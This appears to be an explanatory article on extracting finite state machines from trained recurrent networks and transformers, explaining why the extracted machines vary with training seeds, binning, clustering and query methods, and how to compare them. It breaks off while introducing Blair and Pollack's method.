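# Why state machines extracted from neural networks differ between training runs and extraction settings

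## How a state machine is read out of a trained network

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden vector, from each symbol to the next. Researchers train such networks to accept or reject strings, and some make no errors on the test strings, but it is hard to tell from the numbers how they do it. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to summarise trained networks as deterministic finite automata (DFAs), a step called extraction. A DFA, or state machine, has finitely many states. It reads a string one symbol at a time, moves to exactly one next state after each symbol, and accepts or rejects the string at the end. A person can draw a small DFA on a page, check it by hand and run it on strings of any length.

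Extraction can yield different machines even from networks that are equally accurate in tests. In *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, Watrous and Kuhn trained five small networks on the language of strings that contain only 1s. The networks had the same design and training strings, and differed only in their training seed, the random number that sets a network's starting weights. The networks from seeds 72 and 987235 both classified all 2,047 strings of up to ten symbols correctly. Seed 72 yielded the smallest machine that recognises the language, while seed 987235 yielded a correct but larger one, and Watrous and Kuhn found no way of dividing up its hidden values that gave the smallest. On the language of repeated 10s, seed 987235 gave the smallest machine, while seed 89340, also perfect up to length ten, gave a larger one.

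Some of this difference is harmless, because the larger machine accepts the same strings as the smaller and a standard procedure shrinks it. But the two networks trained on strings of 1s also behaved differently on a string of 100 ones. The output of the seed 72 network held steady. In the other network, the hidden units began to oscillate after about the 30th symbol and the output fell to near zero, which counts as a rejection, although both extracted machines correctly accept the string. This error does not appear on strings of 15 symbols or fewer.

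### The smallest machine for a language

A DFA has five parts: a finite set of states, an alphabet of symbols, a transition function that gives the next state for every pair of state and symbol, a start state, and a set of accepting states. van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, use a simple example, a machine that checks whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. It has two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". It starts in "even", switches state on every 1, stays in the same state on every 0, and accepts if it ends in "odd". When it reads 1101, it moves to "odd" on the first 1, returns to "even" on the second, stays there on the 0, and moves to "odd" on the last 1, so it accepts.

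Infinitely many DFAs can accept exactly the same strings. For example, splitting the state "even" into "even, with no 1 yet" and "even, after at least two 1s" gives a three-state machine that accepts the same strings as the original. The two new states are redundant because, whatever symbols come next, the result is the same from either one. A minimal DFA has no redundant states and no states that are unreachable from the start state.

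A classical result, the Myhill-Nerode theorem, says where the states of the minimal DFA come from. Take two prefixes, that is, two beginnings of strings. They lead to the same state of the minimal DFA exactly when every possible continuation gets the same verdict after the one as after the other. Consider the language of strings that never contain three 0s in a row. The prefixes 1, 0, 00 and 000 all need separate states:

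- After 000 every continuation ends in rejection, which is true of none of the other three.
- Adding a single 0 makes 00 into a rejected string but leaves 0 and 1 acceptable.
- Adding 00 makes 0 into a rejected string but not 1.

Every other prefix behaves like one of these four, so the minimal DFA has four states. If a language's prefixes fall into infinitely many such groups, no DFA recognises the language.

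The theorem refers only to the language, so the minimal DFA is unique up to the naming of its states, however it was obtained. If two extracted machines still differ in more than their state names after minimisation, they must accept different sets of strings.

Van Rossem and Saxe minimise their extracted machines with Hopcroft's algorithm, a standard method that starts by dividing the states into two groups, accepting and rejecting. It splits a group whenever a symbol sends some of its states into a given group and the rest elsewhere. When no more splits are possible, each group becomes one state. They trained a network with 100 hidden units on the parity of every string of up to ten symbols. The machine they extracted from it had far more than two states, and minimisation reduced it to the two-state parity machine.

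Minimisation cannot repair extraction errors. If extraction gets one transition wrong, states that should have identical futures may no longer have them, and the algorithm will correctly keep them separate. A small error can therefore leave a minimal machine with many states.

### The networks

All the networks in this literature repeatedly apply one function, which computes a new hidden vector from the previous hidden vector and the current symbol. The types of network differ in the form of this function. An output function then maps the last hidden vector to a decision. In a sense, such a network is already a state machine whose states are its hidden vectors, though it may have infinitely many of them.

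The Elman network, the original form, computes the new hidden vector h′ from the symbol's code x and the old hidden vector h as h′ = tanh(Ux + Vh + b), where U and V are weight matrices, b is a bias vector, and tanh squashes each entry to between −1 and 1.

The LSTM (long short-term memory) carries a second vector, the memory, and has learned gates that control how much of it to keep, overwrite and pass on. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav) joins the two vectors into one of twice the length for extraction. The GRU (gated recurrent unit) also has gates but only one vector. Both are easier to train than the Elman network and retain information for longer.

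A second-order network has a weight for every combination of old hidden unit, input symbol and new hidden unit: h′ᵢ = g(Σ Wᵢⱼₖ hⱼ xₖ), summed over j and k, where g squashes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Each symbol is usually coded as a list of zeros with a single 1, so only one value of k contributes to the sum. In effect, each symbol has its own weight matrix, which the network applies to the hidden vector when that symbol arrives. A DFA's transition table similarly has one column per symbol, which is why early extraction work favoured this design. Giles, Miller and colleagues reported in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks* that, in preliminary runs, networks without the products hⱼxₖ led to the same DFAs but took longer to train and failed more often.

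### The standard test languages

Testing extraction requires languages whose minimal DFA, the target machine, is already known. Most papers use seven languages that Tomita introduced in 1982, whose strings consist of 0s and 1s.

| Language | Strings it accepts | States in the minimal DFA | Accepted strings among the 2,047 of length 10 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1s | 2 | 11 |
| 2 | 10 repeated any number of times | 3 | 6 |
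| 3 | no odd run of 1s with an odd run of 0s anywhere after it | 5 | 652 |
| 4 | no 000 | 4 | 1,103 |
| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 | 683 |
| 6 | number of 0s minus number of 1s is a multiple of 3 | 3 | 683 |
| 7 | some 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, any of them possibly absent | 5 | 561 |

The string counts come from Watrous and Kuhn. The state counts include the "sink", a rejecting state that no symbol leads out of. Languages 5 and 6 have no sink. Weiss and colleagues, among others, leave the sink out of their drawings, so a count taken from a drawing can be one too low.

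A network that rejected everything would score above 99% on languages 1 and 2 if the test set were all short strings. Language 5 is hard to train on, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, suggest that this is because changing any one symbol of an accepted string turns it into a rejected one. Papers also define language 3 differently. In Wang and colleagues' version, an even run of 0s must follow every odd run of 1s. Read literally, this applies only to the 0s that come directly after, so it allows 100110, which the definition in the table rejects. Both versions need five states, so comparing sizes would not reveal the difference.

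### Extraction by quantisation

The older family of methods quantises the network's hidden vectors, which means dividing their continuous space into finitely many regions and treating each region as a state. Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992), in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks*, divided the range of each hidden unit into equal bins. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied the quality of the rules extracted from recurrent networks. Later versions change individual steps but keep the same overall procedure.

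The first step is to run the trained network on a set of strings and record the hidden vector after every symbol. Wang and colleagues recorded vectors while testing their networks on strings of 3 to 15 symbols. When Weiss and colleagues tried the method for comparison, they took 5,000 different prefixes from the training set.

The next step is to divide the space of hidden vectors into regions. Equal binning splits each unit's range into q intervals, and each combination of intervals is a region. For q = 2 and values between 0 and 1, the hidden vector (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) becomes 1, 0, 0. A network with N hidden units has q to the power N possible regions, so with two bins, eight units give 256 regions and fifty give more than a quadrillion. Most regions stay empty, but Weiss and colleagues found that 500 seconds was often too short to finish exploring the occupied ones in networks of 50 to 500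 units per layer.

Clustering avoids this growth. In k-means, the researcher chooses a number K, and the algorithm places K centres among the recorded vectors. It then assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. A self-organising map also fits a set of centres, but it arranges them on a grid, and when one centre moves, its neighbours on the grid move with it. *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network* (Dave, Giles and colleagues, 2024) uses both methods.

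Watrous and Kuhn instead compared each hidden vector with stored examples. If each of its numbers lay within a threshold of an example's, they counted the vector as an old state. Otherwise, they stored it as a new one. On the language of 1s, the threshold was 0.1 for seed 72 and 0.06 for seed 987235. On the language of repeated 10s, it was 0.00001 and 0.0022 for the two perfect networks. So the machines in the opening example came from different seeds and different extraction settings. Watrous and Kuhn's search for a smaller machine makes it unlikely that the setting alone explains the gap in size, but it was not a controlled comparison.

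Once the regions are defined, Omlin and Giles find the transitions between them, starting from the region that holds the initial hidden vector. They feed in each symbol, see which region the network lands in, and repeat this from each new region they reach. Each region's outgoing transitions are therefore based on only the first hidden vector to reach it. The justification is that the network is continuous, so a small change in the current hidden vector should make only a small change in the next one.

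Wang and colleagues instead count where the recorded vectors in each region go on each symbol, and keep only the most frequent destination. Discarded transitions are a sign that the region may be too coarse. Suppose two groups of hidden vectors move to different regions on the symbol 0. If K is too small, k-means may put both groups in one region, which then appears to have two possible next states even though the network is deterministic. Keeping only the more frequent one gives the extracted machine a single next state, but it is the wrong one for the smaller group.

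The next step is to label each region as accepting or rejecting. Dave and colleagues use a majority vote among the strings that end in the region. Exploration methods like Omlin and Giles's use the network's classification of the one vector that represents the region. The last step is to minimise the state machine.

An invented example shows how the choice of bins affects the extracted state machine. Suppose a parity network has two hidden units, reading a 0 leaves the hidden vector unchanged, and reading 1s produces the following.

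| String so far | Hidden vector | Region with 2 bins per unit | Region with 3 bins per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (0.1, 0.2) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | (0.9, 0.3) | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| 11 | (0.2, 0.7) | 0, 1 | 0, 2 |
| 111 | (0.8, 0.4) | 1, 0 | 2, 1 |

A fourth 1 brings the vector back to (0.2, 0.7). With the same weights, two bins per unit give a three-state machine and three bins give a four-state machine. Both minimise to the two-state parity machine, because both binnings put odd and even prefixes in separate states. With a single region (K = 1), the machine would have one state and could only accept every string or reject every string. Wang and colleagues note that a K smaller than the number of states in the target machine can never give the right machine. A larger K usually does no harm if minimisation removes the extra states.

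In practice, few researchers extract only one machine. Dave and colleagues use quantisation to extract five machines per network, with increasing numbers of states, and keep the one that scores best on a validation set. In their comparison, Weiss and colleagues tried seven values of K between 1 and 31 and kept the machine that agreed best with the network. Giles and colleagues suggest extracting with several values of q, from several networks, and choosing the small minimal machine that appears most often. A published machine has therefore often been selected from several candidates, and some of its apparent stability may be due to that selection.

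### Extraction from the network's answers

Query-based extraction builds a DFA from the network's classifications of chosen strings, then searches for strings that the two classify differently. Weiss and colleagues use a learning algorithm called L*, which revises the DFA after each disagreement until the search finds no more or time runs out.

L* proposes only minimal machines, so the machines it extracts have no redundant states. In one of Weiss and colleagues' experiments, ten LSTMs with 50 hidden units per layer had an average test accuracy that rounds to 100%. Their target machines had 5 states each, but the extracted machines had 10.8 on average. Since the extra states are not redundant, some of the extracted machines must accept a different language from the target. This happens either because the network does too, on strings that the test set missed, or because the search ended before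 it had corrected the DFA.

### Where chance and choice enter

Between the decision to train a network and the finished drawing of a machine, the result can change at many points:

- The training seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data.
- The initial hidden vector is what the network holds before the first symbol. Watrous and Kuhn set it to zero, while Wang and colleagues drew it at random, ten times for each language, and trained a new network each time.
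- The strings matter twice, in training and in recording. Wang and colleagues used none shorter than three symbols, and the machines they show for languages 3, 4 and 7 have 6, 5 and 7 states in place of 5, 4 and 5. The additional states encode the minimum length.
- The clustering seed places the first centres in k-means, and different placements can settle into different groupings.
- K, the number of bins or the distance threshold sets how finely the method cuts.
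- Ties and ordering need some rule. Two destinations may be equally frequent, or a region may have an equal vote for accept and reject. In exploration, Giles and colleagues warn that a different branching order could produce a different DFA.
- The stopping rule limits how long a search runs, and the selection rule picks one machine from several candidates.

The training seed, the training strings and the initial hidden vector can change what the network computes. The remaining items change only the description of the network.

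Informal accounts often say that "the same network" gives different machines, which can mean two things. One is that the same architecture was trained again from another seed. The two networks then have different weights and may classify some strings differently, so two different machines could both be accurate. The other is that two machines were extracted from the same weights. Both then describe the same language, so if they still differ after minimisation, at least one of them disagrees with the network on some string. In either case, the machines may differ only in redundant states. Giles and colleagues found that every machine looked unique before minimisation, but large groups of them, from networks with different sizes and starting weights, had the same minimal form.

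Their experiment on an unknown language repeated both the training and the extraction. A program generated a random minimal DFA with ten states, which they did not look at, and they trained two networks with ten hidden units and two with six on its strings. Three of the four runs converged. They extracted the correct ten-state machine from one of the larger networks at q = 2 and from the converged smaller network at q = 2, 3 and 4, so networks of different sizes yielded the same minimal machine. The other minimised machines, from other values of q, all differed from one another, and most had more than 100 states. In the larger network that yielded the correct machine at q = 2, a finer partition produced a wrong machine from the same weights.

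## How to tell whether two extracted machines differ

Two minimal machines with different languages may disagree on a single string or on half of all strings. Researchers measure the difference in several ways, and the same pair can be nearly identical on one measure and far apart on another. In an invented example, two machines read strings of 0s and 1s. Machine A accepts every string that ends in 1. Machine B also requires another 1 within the two positions before the final 1, so it accepts 11 and 101 but rejects 1 and 1001.

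| State | Latest symbols | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (start) | nothing yet, or 0 | A1 | A2 | no |
| A2 | 1 | A1 | A2 | yes |
| B1 (start) | no 1 in the last two | B1 | B2 | no |
| B2 | 1, with no 1 in the two before it | B4 | B3 | no |
| B3 | 1, with another 1 in the two before it | B4 | B3 | yes |
| B4 | 1 and then 0 | B1 | B3 | no |

Both machines are minimal.

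### Counting states

The number of states before minimisation depends mostly on the extraction settings, so a difference in that number is not evidence that the two machines accept different languages.

If two minimised machines have different numbers of states, they accept different languages, because each language has only one minimal DFA. A has two states and B has four, so they accept different languages. Machines with the same number of states can also differ. Over the symbols 0 and 1, 24 different languages have a two-state minimal DFA, because there are two ways to choose the accepting state, three ways for the start state to lead to the other state, and four ways to draw the other state's transitions. Machine A and the parity machine are two of the 24. They disagree half the time on random strings of two or more symbols in which 0 and 1 are equally likely.

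The number of states is also a poor guide to how much two machines differ. Removing just the empty string from the language of only 1s increases its minimal DFA from two states to three. Dave and colleagues report the smallest, largest and most common number of states across ten seeds. A wide range shows that the extracted languages vary, but not how many strings they differ on.

### Running both machines in parallel

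An exact test feeds the same symbols to both machines and tracks the pair of states they are in. These pairs are the states of a new machine, the product automaton. If some reachable pair combines an accepting state with a rejecting one, the machines accept different languages. Otherwise, they agree on strings of every length. Machines with m and n states have only m × n pairs, so the test always ends.

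A and B start in the pair (A1, B1). A 0 leaves them there, and a 1 takes them to (A2, B2), where A accepts and B rejects, which proves that the machines differ. The only other reachable pairs are (A1, B4) and (A2, B3), and the machines agree in both. B never accepts where A rejects, so A accepts every string that B accepts. Heemstra, Martens and Wijs (2025), in *Evaluating Massively Parallel Algorithms for DFA Minimisation, Equivalence Checking and Inclusion Checking*, use the same pairing of states to check whether two languages are equal and whether one includes the other.

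Two machines with 200 states each have 40,000 pairs of states, which a computer can check almost instantly. A method by Hopcroft and Karp avoids checking most of them. It groups states that must be equivalent if the two machines accept the same language. Once it has grouped p with q and q with r, it does not need to compare p with r. Each merge reduces the number of groups by one, so two machines with m and n states need at most m + n − 1 merges. *Testing the Equivalence of Regular Languages* (2009) gives a running time that is, for practical purposes, proportional to the number of symbols times m + n.

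The exact test therefore takes little enough computation to include when comparing extracted machines. But it only shows whether two machines are equivalent, so a pair that differs on one string gets the same result as a pair that differs on half of them.

### The shortest string on which they disagree

If the search through the pairs tries strings in order of length, the first string it finds on which the machines disagree is a shortest such string. For A and B, that string is 1.

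*Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (2025) proves that this string has at most m + n − 2 symbols. The proof pools the states of both machines and groups those that no string of length 0 can tell apart, then those that no string of length 1 or less can tell apart, and so on. At length 0 there are two groups, accepting and rejecting. If an increase in length splits no group, further increases won't split any either. Since there are m + n states and they start in two groups, at most m + n − 2 splits can follow. *Remarks on separating words* (2011) notes that the limit cannot be lowered. Machine A and the parity machine reach it. They have two states each, so the limit is two, and they agree on the empty string, 0 and 1 but disagree on 10 and 11.

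If a four-state machine and a ten-state machine over a two-symbol alphabet agree on all 8,191 strings of up to 12 symbols, they are equivalent. Agreement up to a fixed length does not guarantee that a machine is equivalent to a network, because the network may have infinitely many states.

A string that the two machines classify differently can also help find the cause of the difference, because a researcher can run the original networks on it. If the machines come from networks trained with different seeds, and each network classifies the string as its own machine does, then the networks themselves differ. If both networks classify it the same way, at least one of the extractions is wrong on that string. When both machines come from the same network, that network's output shows which machine is wrong.

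A single string on which two machines disagree does not describe the pattern behind the disagreement. A third, "distinguishing" machine can capture a difference between their languages by accepting only strings that belong to one language, at least one of which does not belong to the other. *Deciding minimal distinguishing DFAs is NP-complete* (2023) gives a pair of machines for which a distinguishing machine needs only two states, although the shortest string they disagree on is a run of seven a's. Finding the smallest distinguishing machine is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

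### How often they disagree

The probability that two machines disagree on a string measures how much they differ, but it depends on how the strings are drawn. For A and B on random strings, this probability changes with string length.

| Length | Strings on which A and B disagree | Probability of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 01 | 1/4 |
| 3 or more | all that end in 001 | 1/8 |

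The product automaton gives these values without sampling. All the probability starts on the pair A1, B1. With each symbol, half the probability on every pair moves along its 0 transition and the other half along its 1 transition. The probability of disagreement is the probability on A2, B2 after the last symbol.

A single disagreement rate for A and B depends on which string lengths and symbols are likely, so it is hard to interpret without the string distribution. If every length from 1 to 10 is equally likely, A and B disagree on 17.5% of strings. If all 2,047 strings of up to ten symbols are equally likely, the figure is 12.6%, because most of those strings are long. The symbol probabilities matter even more. When each symbol is a 1 with probability 0.9, strings ending in 001 are rare, and the machines disagree on only 0.9% of strings of three or more symbols.

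The rate of disagreement can also keep shrinking towards zero as strings get longer, without ever reaching it, instead of levelling off as it does here. A machine that accepts only strings made entirely of 1s and a machine that rejects everything disagree on one string of each length, which is one in 1,024 at length ten and about one in a million at length twenty.

Two machines can also stop disagreeing altogether once strings are long enough. *The DFAs of Finitely Different Languages* shows that, for any finite set of strings over two or more symbols, there are two machines that disagree on exactly those strings. The two machines in the proof differ only in their start state. Each state records the symbols read so far and where the machine started. Once the string is longer than every string in the set, the machines discard the record of the start and are in the same state as each other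 after every further symbol. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) proves that if two machines with at most s states disagree on only finitely many strings, they agree on every string of 2s − 1 symbols or more.

A test set of long strings can miss differences between two machines. Dave and colleagues test on 2,000 strings of 2 to 50 symbols and another 2,000 of 51 to 100. If two machines with up to 26 states each disagree on only finitely many strings, the longer strings cannot reveal the difference, however many are tested. The shorter strings could, unless the machines disagree only on the empty string or on strings of one symbol.

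### Accuracy, fidelity and consistency

Papers on extraction usually compare a machine with something other than a second machine. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) set out the usual criteria for judging rules extracted from neural networks in general: accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility. Jacobsson applied these criteria to recurrent networks in a 2005 review, which is also the first part of a thesis, *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2006).

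Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, writes accuracy and fidelity as probabilities over a set of test strings. Let M(x) be the extracted machine's verdict on the string x, N(x) the network's and T(x) the correct one. Then:

- accuracy = 1 − the probability that M(x) ≠ T(x)
- fidelity = 1 − the probability that M(x) ≠ N(x)

Consistency between machines M₁ and M₂ from two training runs can be measured as the probability that M₁(x) = M₂(x). Older definitions include Jacobsson's, which is the extent to which different networks trained on the same task yield equivalent rules, and Zhou's, which requires rules from different training sessions to classify the test examples in the same way. On a test set of strings that all end in 0, machines A and B would be consistent by Zhou's definition, although they are not equivalent.

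When the network makes a mistake on a string, the extracted machine can match the network (fidelity) or the target (accuracy), but not both. Zhou concludes that someone who trains a network only to obtain good rules should drop fidelity as a criterion, while someone who wants to understand the network should drop accuracy. Both should keep consistency. An inquiry into why machines vary fits the second purpose, since low fidelity reveals a fault in the extraction.

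Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, tabulate the two measures separately, and their results include extremes in both directions. They extracted Moore machines from transformers. A transformer is a network that computes each output directly from all the symbols so far, and a Moore machine is a DFA whose states can carry labels other than "accept" and "reject". They ran training three times for each language on strings of 32 symbols, and scored the last ten positions of strings of 100 symbols.

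For the language of only 1s, one set of transformers was trained on accepted strings alone. These transformers got none of the scored positions right, yet the extracted machines predicted their outputs perfectly. Accepted strings never reach the sink state, so the transformers did not learn it and the machines left it out. All three runs failed this way, so machines from different seeds can agree with each other and with their transformers and still be wrong about the language.

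On parity, the transformers were right for about the first 17 symbols on average, and at only 46% of the scored positions. Extraction still returned the exact parity machine, which has perfect accuracy, in two of the three runs. Across all three runs, the extracted machines had poor fidelity, matching the transformers at about 50% of the scored positions. A reader who saw only the two correct machines would wrongly conclude that the transformers had learned parity.

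Jacobsson found no study of recurrent networks that had tested fidelity separately from accuracy, and very little work on consistency. The studies mostly used networks that did well on their task, for which accuracy and fidelity are nearly equal. Jacobsson also suggested using extracted machines to measure the distance between two networks, because comparing their weights is unreliable. Networks with very different weights can behave the same way, and a small change in weights can change behaviour greatly. How well this works depends on fidelity. If two machines have fidelities of 99% and 98% and disagree on 10% of strings, the networks disagree on between 7% and 13%. If both fidelities were 90%, the range would be 0% to 30%, which is too wide to tell whether the networks differ at all.

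### Equal accuracy, different languages

Dave and colleagues measure stability by the standard deviation of accuracy across ten training seeds. This shows how much accuracy depends on the seed, but it does not compare the machines themselves, which can differ greatly even when the standard deviation is zero.

Machines A and B can show this. Let the target language be the strings that end in 1 and have another 1 among the three symbols before it. On random strings of four or more symbols:

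- A wrongly accepts the strings that end in 0001, which are 1/16 of the total.
- B wrongly rejects the strings that end in 1001, which are also 1/16 of the total.

Both machines have an accuracy of 93.75%. If one seed produced A and another produced B, the standard deviation of accuracy would be zero, even though the machines disagree on one string in eight. Two machines that each misclassify a fraction e of the strings, where e is at most a half, can disagree on any fraction from 0 to 2e. High accuracy therefore limits disagreement on the kind of strings used to measure it. At 99% accuracy, the machines can disagree on at most 2% of those strings, compared with 40% at 80% accuracy.

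A large standard deviation in accuracy is also ambiguous. Nine seeds at 100% and one at 50% give a standard deviation of 15.8 percentage points, the figure Dave and colleagues report for LSTM networks on Tomita's language 6, but a moderate spread across all ten seeds could give the same number. Listing the ten accuracies would distinguish these cases, and checking the 45 pairs of machines for equivalence would show how many different languages the machines recognize.

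Some versions of accuracy miss errors even on the strings they cover. In character prediction, a network reads a string and predicts at each point which symbols could validly come next. Sequence accuracy counts the string as accepted only if the network predicted every one of its symbols, and the end of the string, to be valid. Once the string contains a symbol that the network ruled out, later predictions no longer affect the score. Adriaensen and Maene point out that a network can therefore score perfectly without representing the sink. Their example is a machine that tracks a position on a row of squares and stays put when a step would take it past either end. With suitable labels on its states, it gets perfect sequence accuracy on brackets nested to a limited depth, even though that is a different language, in which a step past either end makes the string permanently invalid.

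### Scoring a clustering before it becomes a machine

All the measures so far apply to finished machines. In *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) introduce a measure for the clusters of hidden vectors. They feed each string to the network and the target machine at the same time, and label each hidden vector with the target machine's current state. They then cluster the vectors without using the labels, and check how much each cluster mixes vectors with different labels.

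Let Q be the set of target states, n_k the number of vectors in cluster k, and n_qk the number of those that carry the label q. The ambiguity of the cluster is its entropy, with the logarithm taken to base |Q|, the number of target states:

amb(k) = − Σ (n_qk / n_k) · log_|Q| (n_qk / n_k), summed over the states q in Q.

A cluster's ambiguity is 0 if all its vectors carry the same label and 1 if they are split evenly among all the target states. If there are four target states, and 90% of a cluster's vectors carry one label and 10% another, the ambiguity is −0.9 log₄ 0.9 − 0.1 log₄ 0.1, or about 0.23. With only two target states, the same split gives 0.47, so ambiguities are not directly comparable between languages with different numbers of target states.

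The weighted ambiguity of a whole clustering averages the clusters' scores in proportion to their size:

wamb = Σ amb(k) · n_k / (total number of vectors), summed over the clusters k.

Weighting the clusters by size can change the average a great deal. If that 90/10 cluster holds 900 vectors and nine pure clusters hold ten each, the plain average is 0.02 and the weighted average is 0.21.

A clustering needs at least as many clusters as there are target states to score zero ambiguity, provided the strings reach every state, but one with far too many clusters can score zero trivially because a cluster of one vector is always pure. Muškardin and colleagues therefore report the number of clusters separately, and in some of their runs it was so high that low ambiguity meant little. They also considered normalised mutual information, a common score that takes the number of clusters into account.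 However, it can rank a perfect clustering with a few redundant clusters below a small clustering that mixes states. The perfect clustering is more useful for extraction because minimisation can merge the redundant clusters.

Ambiguity compares the clusters with the target machine, so it can mislead when the network has learned a different machine. If the target is A but the network has learned B, clusters that match B's four states exactly have zero ambiguity, because each of B's states occurs together with only one of A's. The extracted machine will still be B. If the target is B but the network has learned A, having one cluster for each of A's two states describes the network perfectly, but the weighted ambiguity on long random strings is about 0.45.

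## Mathematical arguments: when a continuous network has no single finite description

A regular language is one that some DFA recognises. The standard test languages are all regular, but a network trained on one of them may accept a slightly different set of strings, and its design doesn't guarantee that this set is regular. If the set is regular, the network has exactly one minimal DFA, and two correct extractions must agree. If it isn't, every state machine is only an approximation, and different extraction settings can give different approximations, none of them correct.

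*Fool's Gold* (Kolen, 1993) raised this problem soon after the first extraction papers. In automata theory, two hidden vectors are the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for all future inputs. This is the Myhill-Nerode test, applied to hidden vectors instead of prefixes. Quantisation instead treats two vectors as the same state when they are close together. If it separates distant vectors that lead to the same outputs, this does no harm, since minimisation merges their states. But it can also wrongly combine close vectors that lead to different outputs.

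### Close vectors that drift apart

Kolen's example network has three tanh units and takes no input. At each step it computes a new hidden vector from the old one, and it outputs A if the first unit is below zero and B otherwise. Kolen ran it from 1,000 starting vectors, all within a ball of radius 0.01. At the seventh step, the vectors lay on both sides of the boundary between A and B for the first time. By the 17th they were spreading over a two-dimensional sheet, and after about 50 steps they covered the whole attractor, the set of hidden vectors that the network settles into. The largest distance between two vectors grew exponentially until there was no more room.

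This behaviour, called sensitivity to initial conditions, is characteristic of chaotic systems. An extraction method would put the whole ball in one region. But some vectors in the ball produce A at the seventh step and others produce B, so they are different states by the definition above.

Using smaller regions only delays the problem. Kolen also draws a simpler system that shows this, which doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. Two numbers that differ by a thousandth are about half a unit apart after nine steps. Regions a thousand times narrower would delay this by roughly ten more steps. If the regions are the lower, middle and upper thirds, a number in the lower third can stay there (0.1 becomes 0.2) or move to the middle third (0.3 becomes 0.6). Each number has exactly one successor, but an observer who sees only the thirds would think that the system chooses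 at random. Kolen adds that it is very difficult, and probably intractable, to tell a random system with few states from a deterministic one with many.

The usual extraction methods hide this symptom, because they keep only one next state for each region and symbol.

Kolen's example proves that a very small recurrent network can behave like this. It is weaker evidence about trained networks, because the network in the example was not trained and takes no symbols as input. If a network has learned to remember one fact over hundreds of symbols, its hidden vectors cannot scatter in this way, at least not in the directions that encode the fact.

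### The observers' paradox

Kolen's other argument concerns the choice of boundaries. In his example, a bicycle wheel with a white dot on it spins while an observer looks at regular intervals, writing "l" if the dot is to the left of a vertical line and "r" if it is to the right. The record alternates between runs of r's and runs of l's, and Kolen calls a run of r's and the run of l's that follows it a sentence. At a fixed speed, the wheel produces at most three different sentences, in which the two runs differ in length by at most one: rⁿlⁿ, rⁿlⁿ⁺¹ and rⁿ⁺¹lⁿ.

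Pooling the sentences from wheels of many speeds lets n be any whole number above zero. To check a sentence from this pool, a machine must count the r's it reads, and no DFA can count without limit. The pooled language is context-free, which means that a machine with stack memory can recognise it, as it can recognise correctly nested brackets. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, without changing the wheels, the sentences have three runs of nearly equal length and the pooled language is no longer context-free. It belongs to the larger class of context-sensitive languages, whose recognisers need a more flexible memory.

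Kolen and Jordan Pollack had made the same case in *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*. They concluded that changing the method or fineness of observation can change both the number of apparent states and the class of language, and they called this the observers' paradox.

The argument applies only partly to extraction. A single wheel has at most three sentences, and any finite set of sentences is regular, so the example needs both the pooling and the extra boundary. Unlike the wheel's output, the output of a network trained to accept or reject strings is not up to the observer, because training fixes which hidden vectors count as accepting and therefore fixes the language. The researcher who extracts a machine can choose the other boundaries, but that choice can change the result of a correct extraction only if the language is not regular. Kolen also grants that the whole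 problem may be unimportant to an engineer who trains a network only to obtain a DFA and then discards it.

### A network with one hidden unit

A network with one hidden unit shows how the boundaries matter. The unit's value h starts at 0 and changes to h′ = (h + x)/2 when the network reads a symbol x, which is 0 or 1. Each new symbol becomes the first digit after the point in the binary form of h and moves the earlier symbols one place to the right, so the digits give the string in reverse order. After the string 110, for example, h is 0.011 in binary, or 0.375.

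If the network accepts a string when h is above 0.6, it accepts every string that ends in 11 or 101 and rejects every string that ends in 0. For strings that end in 001, the result depends on earlier symbols. On long random strings in which 0 and 1 are equally likely, h is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of strings on which a machine and the network disagree is therefore the total length of the intervals of h on which they disagree.

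Suppose a researcher divides the range of h into equal bins and labels each bin by majority vote. With two bins, the upper one runs from 0.5 to 1, and 80% of it is accepting, so the machine accepts every string that ends in 1. This is machine A from the earlier examples, and it is wrong whenever h is between 0.5 and 0.6. With eight bins, the one from 0.5 to 0.625 is 20% accepting, so the researcher labels it rejecting and gets machine B.

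| Equal bins | States after minimisation | Disagreement with the network on long random strings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 (machine A) | 10% |
| 3 | 3 | 6.7% |
| 4 | 2 (machine A) | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | none |
| 6 | 3 | 6.7% |
| 8 | 4 (machine B) | 2.5% |
| 32 | 6 | 0.6% |

These five different minimal machines all come from the same weights. The extraction is exact only when the number of bins is a multiple of five, because otherwise no cut falls at 0.6. Adding bins therefore does not always help, since five bins give the exact machine and six do not. A researcher who kept doubling the number of bins from two would never reach the right machine, although it has only five states.

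The only error is in the label of the bin that contains 0.6. It can't be detected from the transitions, because for any number of equal bins, all the values in one bin go to the same bin when the network reads a 0, and likewise when it reads a 1. The sensitivity to initial conditions that Kolen described does not cause the error either, because this network halves the distance between any two values of h at every step.

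### Testing whether a network's language is regular

Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, replaced fixed bins with cuts that the network determines. They apply Hopcroft's minimisation algorithm to the hidden vectors that the network can reach. The algorithm starts with an accepting and a rejecting region, then repeatedly splits any region whose parts are sent to different regions by the same symbol.

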